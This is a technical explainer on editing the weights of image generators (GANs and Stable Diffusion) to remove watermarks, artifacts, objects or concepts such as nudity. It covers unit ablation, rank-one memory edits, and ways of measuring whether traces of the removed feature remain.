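# Removing an unwanted feature from a trained image generator by editing its weights, and testing whether traces remain

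## How image generators store a feature, and three meanings of removal

An image generator is a neural network that learns from a large collection of pictures to produce new pictures of the same kind. It also learns the collection's flaws. A well-studied case is a StyleGANv2 model that generates church exteriors, trained on church photographs from the public LSUN dataset. Some of those photographs carried watermarks, the text that stock-photo agencies print across their previews, and the generator reproduces them. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports 64 watermarks across the middle and 26 along the bottom in 1,000 generated images.

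Removing the text by editing the model means changing some of the network's weights, the numbers set by training, so that the text stops appearing and everything else stays the same. The text is the target feature here, but the target could also be an object, a recurring artifact, an artist's style or nudity. Papers on diffusion models call it the target concept. The original model is the generator before the change, and the edited model is the generator after it. Whether the edited model has lost the feature or merely stopped showing it depends on where a generator stores a feature.

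### Inside a GAN generator

The church model is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Training pits two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. After training, only the generator is used. It takes a latent code $z$, which is a list of random numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers to produce an image $x$. The same code gives essentially the same image every time, so an experimenter can feed one code to both the original model and the edited model and compare the two images.

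Most of the layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every location on a grid. Each of these layers outputs a stack of maps, one for each channel. Each channel is called a unit, and its map shows how active the unit is at each place in the image being generated.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) matched units to objects. They enlarged each unit's map to the size of the image, kept the region above a threshold, and measured its overlap with the region that a separate network had labelled as table, sofa or tree. In one layer of a dining-room generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas. In a network with 14 convolutional layers, units right after the latent code matched almost nothing recognisable, many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, and units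 from layer 10 onward matched materials, edges and colours. Many units in the middle layers therefore represent a table, and later layers render it.

Those activations exist only while the generator is producing one image, but the weights persist. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* treats a layer's weights as a kind of lookup table. At each location, the layer multiplies a feature vector, the key $k$, by its weight matrix $W$ to produce an output pattern, the value $v$, so $v \approx Wk$. In the paper's example, the key has 512 numbers and the value is a 3 × 3 patch of 256 channels, or 2,304 numbers. Similar content in different images produces similar keys, so one stored pairing can be used for every tower top the generator renders. On this view, the watermark is a small group of pairings, and removing it means overwriting them. Bau and colleagues did this by changing one layer's response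 along a single input direction.

### Inside a text-to-image diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by repeatedly removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and a text $c$. The training loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2$. Generation starts from pure noise, which serves as the latent code. The model predicts the noise, subtracts some of it, and repeats these two steps about fifty times.

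Stable Diffusion is an openly released model that follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Researchers were still using version 1.4 for removal experiments in November 2026. An autoencoder compresses pictures to a smaller grid, a denoiser removes noise from that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input and enlarges it again. The text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors called the text embedding. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has another 123 million.

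The embedding reaches the image through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The matrix $Q$ comes from the image features, one row per location, and $d$ is a scaling constant. $K$ and $V$ come from the text embedding, through two weight matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The layer compares each image location with each word and passes on a mixture of the words' contributions, weighted by how well they match. (The literature calls $K$ and $V$ keys and values as well; they are different objects from the keys and values of a GAN layer.)

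Other layers work without the prompt. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) generated two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but self-attention layers, which relate image locations to one another, contributed to the car's features in both cases. A concept is therefore stored in at least two places, the link from its name to the picture and the layers that render it regardless of the prompt.

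The last ingredient is guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced to make images follow their condition more closely. During training they drop the condition at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. Write $\epsilon_{\text{text}}$ for the prediction made with the prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{none}}$ for the one made without it. At generation the sampler combines the two:

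$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_{\text{none}} + \alpha\,[\epsilon_{\text{text}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}}], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The bracket is what the prompt adds to the prediction, and $\alpha$ exaggerates it.

### Why edit the weights

People can also remove a watermark or nudity from a generator's images without editing its weights. They could retouch the images one by one, but this is impractical because the generator can always make more. A filter could instead check each image before the user sees it. The first version of Stable Diffusion shipped with such a filter for sexual content, but users could disable it because the code and weights were public. A filter also has to recognise what it blocks, so the system as a whole still needs information about the unwanted content, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

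Retraining on cleaned data is the thorough option, but it takes a lot of compute. According to Gandikota and colleagues, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

A weight edit takes little computation by comparison. One change to the church generator took about eight seconds on a single graphics card. The edit affects every image the model produces from then on. If somebody publishes the edited weights, the change is included, and there is no separate component to switch off. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues concluded that even a user with access to the weights could not circumvent their erasure. Later experiments have contradicted that claim, and much of the disagreement is about what "removed" was supposed to mean.

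### Three meanings of "removed"

The weakest meaning of removal is absence from samples. A model meets this standard if its target rate, the share of images that contain the feature, is close to zero when people use the model in the ordinary way, with random latent codes and normal prompts.

A stronger meaning of removal is unreachability, where no input produces the feature, not even a rare latent code or a prompt designed to elicit it.

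The strongest meaning of removal is absence from the weights. The network no longer holds what it needs to render the feature, so nobody can bring the feature back by adjusting the network's internals or training it a little further. Any remaining ability to produce or represent the feature is a trace, and a test designed to expose a trace is a probe.

A clean set of samples does not show that a feature is unreachable. If $N$ random images contain no hit, the true rate can still be as high as about $3/N$ at 95 percent confidence, so a thousand generated churches without a watermark are compatible with a true rate of about three watermarks per thousand. The result also depends on which prompts count as ordinary. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) tested a method that steers Stable Diffusion away from nudity during generation. The rate of nudity was 14.1 percent on a benchmark of indirect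 prompts and 85.5 percent on explicit ones.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) observes that a diffusion model tends to return a coherent picture even for a meaningless prompt such as "asdf hjasfk", since each denoising step leads toward plausible images whatever the text. After an edit aimed at dogs, the prompt "image of a dog" often produces a coherent picture without a dog, and experimenters commonly read this as success, as though the model had never learned the word "dog".

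The guidance formula shows why that establishes little. Suppose the edit makes the prediction for "dog" equal to the prediction without a prompt. The bracketed term is then zero, and the model generates an image as if it had no prompt. This could happen because the network can no longer render a dog, or equally because the edit cut the link from one word and left the layers that render fur and paws intact. The pictures would look the same in both cases. But if only the link is gone, another wording may still lead to those layers, and dogs may appear in images made without a prompt.

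Lu and colleagues call the cut link *guidance-based avoidance* and the lost ability *destruction-based removal*. They offer these as conceptual models, and several real methods fit neither cleanly. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to methods built to withstand adversarial prompts, since judging them by their outputs doesn't show what the network still encodes.

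Taken literally, unreachability is probably too much to ask. A diffusion sampler that adds fresh noise at every step gives some probability, however minute, to almost any picture. Zhu therefore replaces the yes-or-no question with a quantity, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the target concept under its own sampling procedure:

$$\mathcal{B}(E) = -\log P(x \in E),$$

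where $E$ is the set of images that contain the concept. A concept that turns up once in a thousand images scores 6.9, and once in a million 13.8. This makes removal a matter of degree, which seems right. In practice Zhu can only estimate the quantity for Stable Diffusion, and the estimates are good for ranking edited models and not for reading off probabilities.

Even if no input can make a generator produce a feature, its weights may still hold information about that feature. Suppose that every route to a tree in a generator of church images runs through twenty units, and an editor forces all twenty to zero. No latent code will now produce a tree, but the later layers that turn those units' activity into trunks and leaves are unchanged, and lifting the block restores the trees. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from diffusion models in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*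 They brought back erased objects such as bicycles by adding fixed patterns to an edited model's internal activations, without changing the prompts or weights. They took the patterns from the original model, so some of the information about the objects may have come from the patterns rather than the edited model.

### The reference model

We can test whether a feature is absent from the weights by comparing the edited model with a reference model, which is trained without that feature. For the church generator, the reference model would be the same network trained from scratch on the same photographs minus the watermarked ones. If the feature is absent, the edited model should show no more trace of it than the reference model does.

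The literature on machine unlearning calls retraining from scratch the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues rightly keep the term in quotation marks, because somebody has to decide what training "without the feature" excludes. Excluding only copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may leave in pictures of people in Spiderman costumes, while excluding everything red, blue or spider-like would remove far more than Spiderman. Two training runs on identical data can also yield models that respond quite differently to the same prompt, so a single retrained model is an unreliable reference for measuring small differences.

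Reference models also generalise beyond their training images. CommonCanvas is a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. These include people's own photographs from places like Disney World, but no unlicensed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse. The model still produces a recognisable likeness from the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. In a hand check of 10,000 pictures, the filter had cut the number containing artwork from 315 to about 70. Most of the remaining artwork was sculptures, logos and installations, and none was paintings. They also avoided CLIP, the usual text encoder, because its training on captioned images might have introduced artistic styles. They then fine-tuned the model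 on between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. In a user study, 76.2 percent of participants preferred its images for artistic style to those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name alone. Blank Canvas was chosen only 31.5 percent of the time when compared with a stronger technique applied to Stable Diffusion.

A model with almost no exposure to painting can learn a painter's style from a couple of dozen examples. So when an edited model is retrained and quickly relearns a removed feature, that is weak evidence that a trace remained, unless a reference model learns the feature more slowly. Blank Canvas is only a rough reference for Stable Diffusion, which trained on some 600 million images and uses a different text encoder.

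### Four measures

Experiments on removal report the same few numbers again and again.

- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two collections of images by the mean and covariance of the features that a standard image classifier computes for them; lower means more alike.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how far apart two individual images are in a neural network's internal features, with zero for identical images.
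- CLIP score is the similarity between an image and a text according to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.
- Classifier accuracy is the share of images made for a given class, say "church", that a pretrained classifier assigns to that class.

Whether a high or low score is better depends on whether the test measures removal of the target concept or preservation of others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) follows a common protocol, in which a low CLIP score on prompts for the erased concept indicates strong removal and a low FID on other concepts indicates that they survived. Classifier accuracy should likewise fall for the target class and hold steady for the rest. LPIPS suits paired comparisons, where both models receive the same latent code. Bau, Liu and colleagues computed it only outside the region they meant to change, so any distance counted as an unintended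 side effect. FID compares whole collections of images and can miss damage confined to a few. Papers also scale the CLIP score differently, with a good match near 0.3 in some and near 30 in others, so its values are best compared within one paper.

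## Zeroing the units that draw an object or artifact

One way to remove a feature from a GAN is to find the units that draw it and hold them at zero. Bau and colleagues developed this method in *GAN Dissection* on Progressive GANs, which came before StyleGAN. Their training begins with a generator of 4 × 4 pixel images and adds layers that double the resolution (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing*). The generators in *GAN Dissection* produce churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and similar scenes. Most of the edits are in layer 4, which has 512 units, each with a map of 8 × 8 cells.

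### Matching units to objects

The method splits the generator at the chosen layer, whose output is $r = h(z)$. The later layers turn $r$ into the image $x = f(r)$. Because the image depends only on $r$, the information that a tree will appear must already be in $r$. Zeroing a few units can remove the tree only if a few units carry that information, rather than all 512 together.

To find candidates, Bau and colleagues score the overlap between each unit $u$ and each object class $c$ as intersection over union:

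$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u \cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u \cup S_c|}.$$

Here $M_u$ is the region where the unit's map exceeds a threshold, $S_c$ is the region that a segmentation network labels as $c$, and the averages run over random latent codes. A score of 1 means that the two regions always coincide, and 0 that they never overlap. The threshold is chosen separately for each pair of unit and class to make the unit's region as informative as possible about where the object is (formally, to maximise the mutual information of the two regions divided by their joint entropy).

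One table unit in the dining-room generator scored 0.34, and a sofa unit in the living-room generator scored 0.29. These scores look low because the maps are too coarse to trace the outline of a table. In the church generator, unit 365 draws trees, unit 43 domes and unit 276 towers.

The labels are mostly right when the segmentation network has a class for what the unit draws. Crowd workers looked at the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator and gave consistent descriptions of 201. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those, and raters accepted 149 of its labels. It could not label a unit that fires on letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, because the segmentation network has no class for it. Someone has to mark the region by hand when the target is a feature like this.

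### Forcing units off and on

A unit that overlaps with trees need not cause them. Bau and colleagues therefore intervene. They take a set of units $U$ and either ablate it, by forcing its activations to zero, or insert it, by forcing its activations to a high constant $k$. The constant is the units' average activation at places where the object appears. All other activations stay as they were. If $x_a$ is the image after ablation and $x_i$ the image after insertion, the average causal effect of the units on class $c$ is

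$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)],$$

where $s_c$ indicates whether the segmentation network finds $c$ at location $P$. They divide $s_c$ by its average in unmodified images, so that rare and common objects are comparable.

This quantity combines the units' ability to create an object with their ability to remove it. A set of units could score well because forcing it on creates many trees, even though forcing it off removes few. Only the ablation term matters for removing trees, and Bau and colleagues report the results of their removal experiments as the share of the object's pixels that disappeared.

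Objects usually depend on several units, and there are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try. The search instead gives each unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. A partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by $1 - \alpha_u$, and a partial insertion replaces the activation $r_u$ with $\alpha_u k_u + (1 - \alpha_u) r_u$. Gradient descent then looks for

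$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \left( -\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \|\alpha\|_2 \right),$$

in which the second term penalises large weights and so favours a small set of units. Each $\alpha_u$ starts at the unit's IoU score divided by the highest score of any unit. The search concentrates on informative locations, since a spot in the sky teaches nothing about doors. Half of the sampled locations already contain the object, and at the other half the object would appear if every unit were forced on. At the end, Bau and colleagues rank the units by weight, keep the top 20 and discard the rest.

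On the church generator, sets of units from this search removed more trees than sets chosen by overlap alone. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that zeroing the 20 units with the highest tree overlap cut tree pixels by 53.3 percent across 10,000 random images. So the remaining trees come from other units in the layer.

The buildings did not change, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had stood. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator computes parts of a building even when a tree will cover them. If so, a network can represent something that never appears in the picture. But the later layers might instead have filled the gap with a plausible wall, which would produce the same picture.

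Insertion shows how much the later layers contribute. When Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at one location, a door appeared with a size, material and orientation that suited the building. Doors appeared most readily where there was already a window, and almost never in the sky or on a tree. The disturbance spread through the later layers, peaked around layer 12, and was stronger on buildings than near trees and sky. The original church generator can draw doors, yet forcing its door units on in the sky rarely produces one, so a failed insertion in an edited model doesn't show that the ability is gone.

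### From an ablation to a weight edit

In these experiments a program overwrites activations while the generator runs. Changing the weights makes the same ablation permanent. At location $p$, a unit computes

$$a_u(p) = \sigma(w_u \cdot k(p) + b_u),$$

where $k(p)$ is the key entering the layer, $w_u$ is the unit's own row of weights, $b_u$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ is an activation function with $\sigma(0) = 0$. If an editor sets $w_u$ and $b_u$ to zero, then $a_u(p) = 0$ at every location and for every latent code, exactly as in the ablation. Zeroing the weights through which the next layer reads the unit has the same effect on the image. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) notes that zeroing is also functionally equivalent to pruning, which cuts the unit out of the network altogether.

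Progressive GANs rescale the activations at each location by their overall size. Zeroing some units before this step makes the others larger, so a weight edit can replace an ablation only if both are applied before the rescaling or both after it.

A unit in layer 4 has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 incoming weights and one bias, so zeroing 20 units overwrites only about 92,000 numbers, or 4 percent of the layer. A unit can also be partially ablated by editing its weights. Multiplying $w_u$ and $b_u$ by $1 - \alpha_u$ scales the unit's output by the same factor, because the activation functions in these networks satisfy $\sigma(cx) = c\,\sigma(x)$ for positive $c$. However, a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every location, so no edit of this kind can remove a tree on the left of an image and keep one on the right. Ablating units only at chosen locations requires a separate program at generation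 time.

The edit removes the zeroed units' original rows from the file, so nobody can recover them by switching off a block. But the other weights are unchanged, and they were trained alongside those units. *Sparse Concept Anchoring* predicts that a removed concept will leave a lasting imprint on the remaining dimensions, which may still be detectable, but presents this as an expectation rather than a result.

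### Artifact units

Bau and colleagues applied the method to artifacts, the distorted or unnatural patches that recur in a generator's images. Since no segmentation class exists for artifacts, a person looked for the responsible units by viewing, for each of the 512 units in layer 4, the ten images out of 1,000 that activated it most strongly. The person flagged units whose images showed obvious defects. Finding 20 artifact units took about ten minutes.

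Zeroing those 20 units reduced FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 randomly chosen units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were zeroed. Bau and colleagues also collected 20,000 judgements from crowd workers on whether a modified image looked more realistic than the original. The workers preferred the modified image 72.4 percent of the time when the 20 selected units were zeroed, and 49.9 percent of the time, about what chance would produce, when random units were zeroed.

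The FID figures do not describe the generator's ordinary output. FID is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images, so its value depends on which images go into each collection. Here the real collection was 50,000 photographs, and the generated one was 10,000 images picked because they strongly activated the 20 artifact units. The experiment therefore shows that the edit repairs bad images. On random samples, where many images have no artifact to begin with, the gain would probably be smaller.

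The exact size of the gain is also unsettled. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), an extended abstract of the same work, reports that FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11 and that the preference is 79.0 percent. These figures agree with the paper's in direction and rough proportion, but they support little more than that.

Bau and colleagues then tried to automate the selection of units, which had been done by hand. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, computed the FID between real photographs and the 10,000 images that activated the unit most. A unit that activates mainly on defective images should get a bad score. Of the 20 worst-scoring units, 10 were also on the hand-picked list. Zeroing the 20 automatically selected units gave an FID of 27.6, almost as good as the 27.14 from the hand-picked ones, and zeroing all 30 units on either list gave 26.1. The two lists gave similar results despite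 sharing only half their units, which suggests that more than 20 units contribute to the artifacts. The automatic result is slightly circular because FID was used both to select the units and to evaluate the repair.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found a flaw in using FID to score units automatically. In a church generator, the unit with the fifth-worst FID was active on natural-looking images. This can happen because FID compares the images that activate a unit most strongly with the full range of real photographs, so a unit that responds mainly to one kind of realistic church also scores badly.

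Their alternative starts from labels on whole images. They sorted 2,000 generated images into normal ones and ones with artifacts, and trained a classifier to tell these and real photographs apart. They then used Grad-CAM to highlight the region of each image that led to its classification, and scored units by their overlap with that region. They corrected the images either by zeroing the worst units in a single layer or by sequential correction, which turned down the worst 20 percent of units in each layer up to the sixth, reducing the worst ones most. The table gives FID for 1,000 artifact images from each of three Progressive GANs.

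| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact images, uncorrected | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst per-unit FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen with the classifier, one layer | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Units chosen with the classifier, sequential | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Images labelled normal | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

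Sequential correction makes artifact images of churches almost as good as normal ones. It barely helps with faces, and the method based on per-unit FID makes them worse. When people relabelled 500 corrected images from each generator, they judged 54.5 percent of the churches, 53.0 percent of the faces and 46.8 percent of the bedrooms to be free of artifacts. They saw at least some improvement in 86 to 96 percent.

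Tousi and colleagues report side effects. Ablating more units shrank a stain in the corner of one church image but also degraded the trees and the church. Some corrected faces lost their glasses even though the defect was in the background, and one face turned to a different angle.

Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, used no labels. They worked with single positions in a unit's map, which they call neurons, and used 30,000 latent codes to estimate how often each one is active. They hypothesized that rarely active neurons produce unusual details, including failures. In a StyleGAN2 face generator, they zeroed the neurons that were active at most 30 percent of the time in three early layers, and the FID of the repaired images fell from 48.9 to 29.6. Zeroing random neurons in the same layers raised it to 178.0. In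 example images from a cat generator and a church generator, watermarks disappeared along with other oddities.

However, rare features are not necessarily unwanted. When Choi and colleagues raised the cutoff to 50 percent, the images kept only their basic content and lost their individual character. Extending the ablation to deeper layers removed most of the background and changed people's hair. The method also treats different locations in the same map differently, so it amounts to adding a mask to the generator rather than editing its shared convolutional weights.

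### Objects that resist removal

Besides artifacts, Bau and colleagues tried to remove ordinary objects from a conference-room generator, zeroing 20 units for each object class and measuring the result on 1,000 random images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

How hard an object is to remove can depend on the kind of scene. The researchers zeroed 20 window units in each of five generators. Windows largely disappeared from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as the conference-room chairs. In some scenes the windows became fewer or smaller, and in others something similar, such as a painting, replaced them. A count of window pixels would record those replacements as successful removals, even if the editor wanted a bare wall.

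Bau and colleagues hypothesize that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how optional the generator has learned it to be. Conference rooms in the training photographs have chairs, so the generator could not learn from them what a conference room looks like without chairs. Bedrooms have windows, which Bau and colleagues connect to modern building codes. One could test the hypothesis by training a generator on a collection in which many bedrooms have no window and seeing whether windows become easier to remove.

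Conference-room chairs may instead be hard to remove because more than 20 units draw them. The experiments zeroed 20 units for every object to keep the comparison fair, but some objects are drawn by more units than others. Zeroing 20 of the living-room generator's 65 sofa units, for instance, would leave 45 in place. If zeroing 80 units removed the chairs and left a believable room, the number of units would have been the obstacle. If the room stopped looking believable before the chairs disappeared, the hypothesis about choice would be more plausible. Both explanations could be true, since a generator that draws chairs in every image may well use many units for them.

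Some evidence suggests that a generator can draw the same feature with different units. Bau and colleagues used the activation of one window unit in a kitchen generator to predict whether an image would contain a large window, and they were right 78.2 percent of the time. But many images had large windows even though the unit was inactive, so other units can probably draw them. Removal can also be incomplete when the scene doesn't need the feature, as with watermarks on images of churches. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues found that zeroing 30 text units left much of the text along the bottom, while zeroing 60 began to alter the rest of the picture.

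Researchers have also applied the approach to diffusion models, where they usually call the units neurons and can use a prompt to help find them. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes several such methods. ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All compare how much individual weights contribute with and without the target concept in the prompt, and prune the weights that stand out. NeurErase switches off neurons in the cross-attention layers, but only during the early denoising steps.

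These methods face the same trade-off between incomplete removal and damage to other content. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) attributes the damage to neurons that encode several concepts at once, so that silencing a neuron to remove nudity, for example, also disturbs unrelated images. It instead breaks the activations down into a larger number of more specific features and edits those. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, found that the set of neurons most closely tied to a concept changed at every training step. This is a problem for methods that retrain the neurons they have located, because a list made from the original model is soon out of date.

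## Removing watermarks with a rank-one weight change

Zeroing a unit removes everything it contributes to the image, so this works badly if a watermark is a faint pattern across many units that also help to draw walls and sky. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues instead edit a combination of units by changing one layer's response along a single input direction. Inputs with no component in that direction produce the same output as before.

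A more obvious approach would be to retouch a few generated images by hand and then adjust all the weights $\theta$ until the generator reproduces them. If $x_{*i}$ is the retouched version of the image from latent code $z_i$, the editor would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\ell\big(G(z;\theta_0),\, G(z;\theta)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \ell\big(x_{*i},\, G(z_i;\theta)\big),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $\theta_0$ its original weights and $\ell$ a perceptual distance between images. The first term keeps other images as they were, and the second enforces the correction. But StyleGANv2 has 30 million parameters, so it can match a handful of retouched images by adapting to their particular look, without learning a change that carries over to new ones. Bau and colleagues therefore edit only one layer and compare the layer's outputs rather than finished images. They then restrict the edit to a direction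 that they derive by treating the layer as a memory.

### A layer as a memory

The idea of using a matrix as a lookup table, called a linear associative memory, goes back to independent work by Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson in the 1970s. If the keys $k_i$ have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another, a matrix can return every value $v_i$ exactly:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T.$$

If we multiply this matrix by $k_j$, every term with $i \neq j$ vanishes because $k_i^T k_j = 0$, leaving $v_j$. Adding $v_* k_*^T$ stores a new pair without changing the old ones if $k_*$ is at right angles to all the old keys. A matrix with 512 columns can store at most 512 such keys.

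A church generator presumably needs many more pairings than that, and the keys for stone and brick are bound to overlap. Kohonen showed that a matrix can hold more pairs if we accept some error and choose the weights that minimise $\sum_i \|v_i - Wk_i\|^2$. With the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, the best weights satisfy

$$W_0 KK^T = VK^T.$$

The cost is that pairings interfere. Changing the value for one key also changes what the layer returns for similar keys.

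Bau and colleagues hypothesize that each layer of a trained generator is a memory of this kind. This is hard to check directly because training minimised a different loss and there is no list of intended values to compare with the layer's outputs.

### Overwriting one pairing

Suppose we want the key $k_*$, which stands for watermark text, to retrieve a new value $v_*$, such as plain background. The new weights should keep the error on the stored pairs as small as possible while returning the new value exactly:

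$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \|V - WK\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W_1 k_* = v_*.$$

This is a constrained least-squares problem. Its solution satisfies $W_1 KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$, where $\Lambda$ is a column vector that makes the constraint hold. Since the original weights already satisfy $W_0KK^T = VK^T$, we can substitute the left side for the right. Writing $C$ for $KK^T$ and multiplying by its inverse gives

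$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

The formula no longer contains the unknown values $V$. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Its direction, $d = C^{-1}k_*$, depends on the key and on the overall statistics of keys in the layer. The new value affects only $\Lambda$. Bau and colleagues say that one rule corresponds to a line of memory that the user can rewrite freely.

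In a purely linear layer, the constraint also determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{d^T k_*}.$$

We can reach the same update without assuming that the layer is an optimal memory. Suppose that $W_0$ is whatever training produced, and that we want to change the layer's outputs as little as possible on average. We then minimise $\mathbb{E}\,\|(W - W_0)k\|^2$ subject to $Wk_* = v_*$. With $C = \mathbb{E}[kk^T]$, the solution is again $W_0 + \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$. ($C$ can be a sum or an average, because $\Lambda$ absorbs the scale.) By this measure, the rank-one update is the least disruptive edit to a linear layer. But we can only find out whether a single key corresponds to something as meaningful as watermark text by experimenting on images.

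The editor estimates $C$ once for each layer and reuses it for every edit. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) describes estimating $C$ by averaging $kk^T$ over a sample of generated features. The example in Bau and colleagues' published code uses 1,000 images for this.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let

$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

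The layer initially copies its input. The off-diagonal 1s in $C$ mean the input's two components tend to be large together and have the same sign. We want the layer to return zero for the key $(1, 0)$.

The inverse of $C$ is $\tfrac13\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$, so the direction is $d = C^{-1}k_* = (\tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$. The current value for the key is $(1, 0)$, and $d^Tk_* = \tfrac23$, which gives $\Lambda = (-\tfrac32, 0)$. Therefore

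$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} -\tfrac32 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} \tfrac23 & -\tfrac13 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A simpler way to get zero for this key is to ablate the first input unit. This amounts to zeroing the first column of $W_0$, which gives $\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$.

The expected squared change in the output is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Delta C \Delta^T)$, where $\Delta = W_1 - W_0$. Only the first row of $\Delta$ matters, because the second is zero. That row is $(-1, 0)$ for the deletion, which gives an expected squared change of 2, and $(-1, 0.5)$ for the rank-one update, which gives 1.5. Both edits remove the target completely, but the expected squared change is 25 percent smaller for the rank-one update.

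The outputs for a few individual keys show how this happens.

| Key | Original output | First column deleted | Rank-one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

The two inputs usually rise and fall together, so the second roughly predicts the first. The update uses half of the second input to restore some of what deletion loses. As a result, the output for a common kind of key such as $(1, 1)$ changes less than it would under deletion, and the output for $(1, 2)$ doesn't change at all. But the output for $(1, -1)$ changes more than it would under deletion, and the output for $(0, 1)$, which deletion leaves alone, changes too. Using $C$ therefore limits the average damage, but common keys count for more than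 rare ones in that average, so an edit could still spoil an unusual kind of image.

For any key $k$, the update changes a linear layer's output by

$$\Delta k = (v_* - W_0k_*)\,\frac{d^Tk}{d^Tk_*}.$$

The fraction measures how closely $k$ resembles the target. It equals 1 for the target itself and 0 for keys at right angles to $d$. An edit can therefore generalise, because it corrects text on a new church to the extent that the text's key resembles the key of the marked text.

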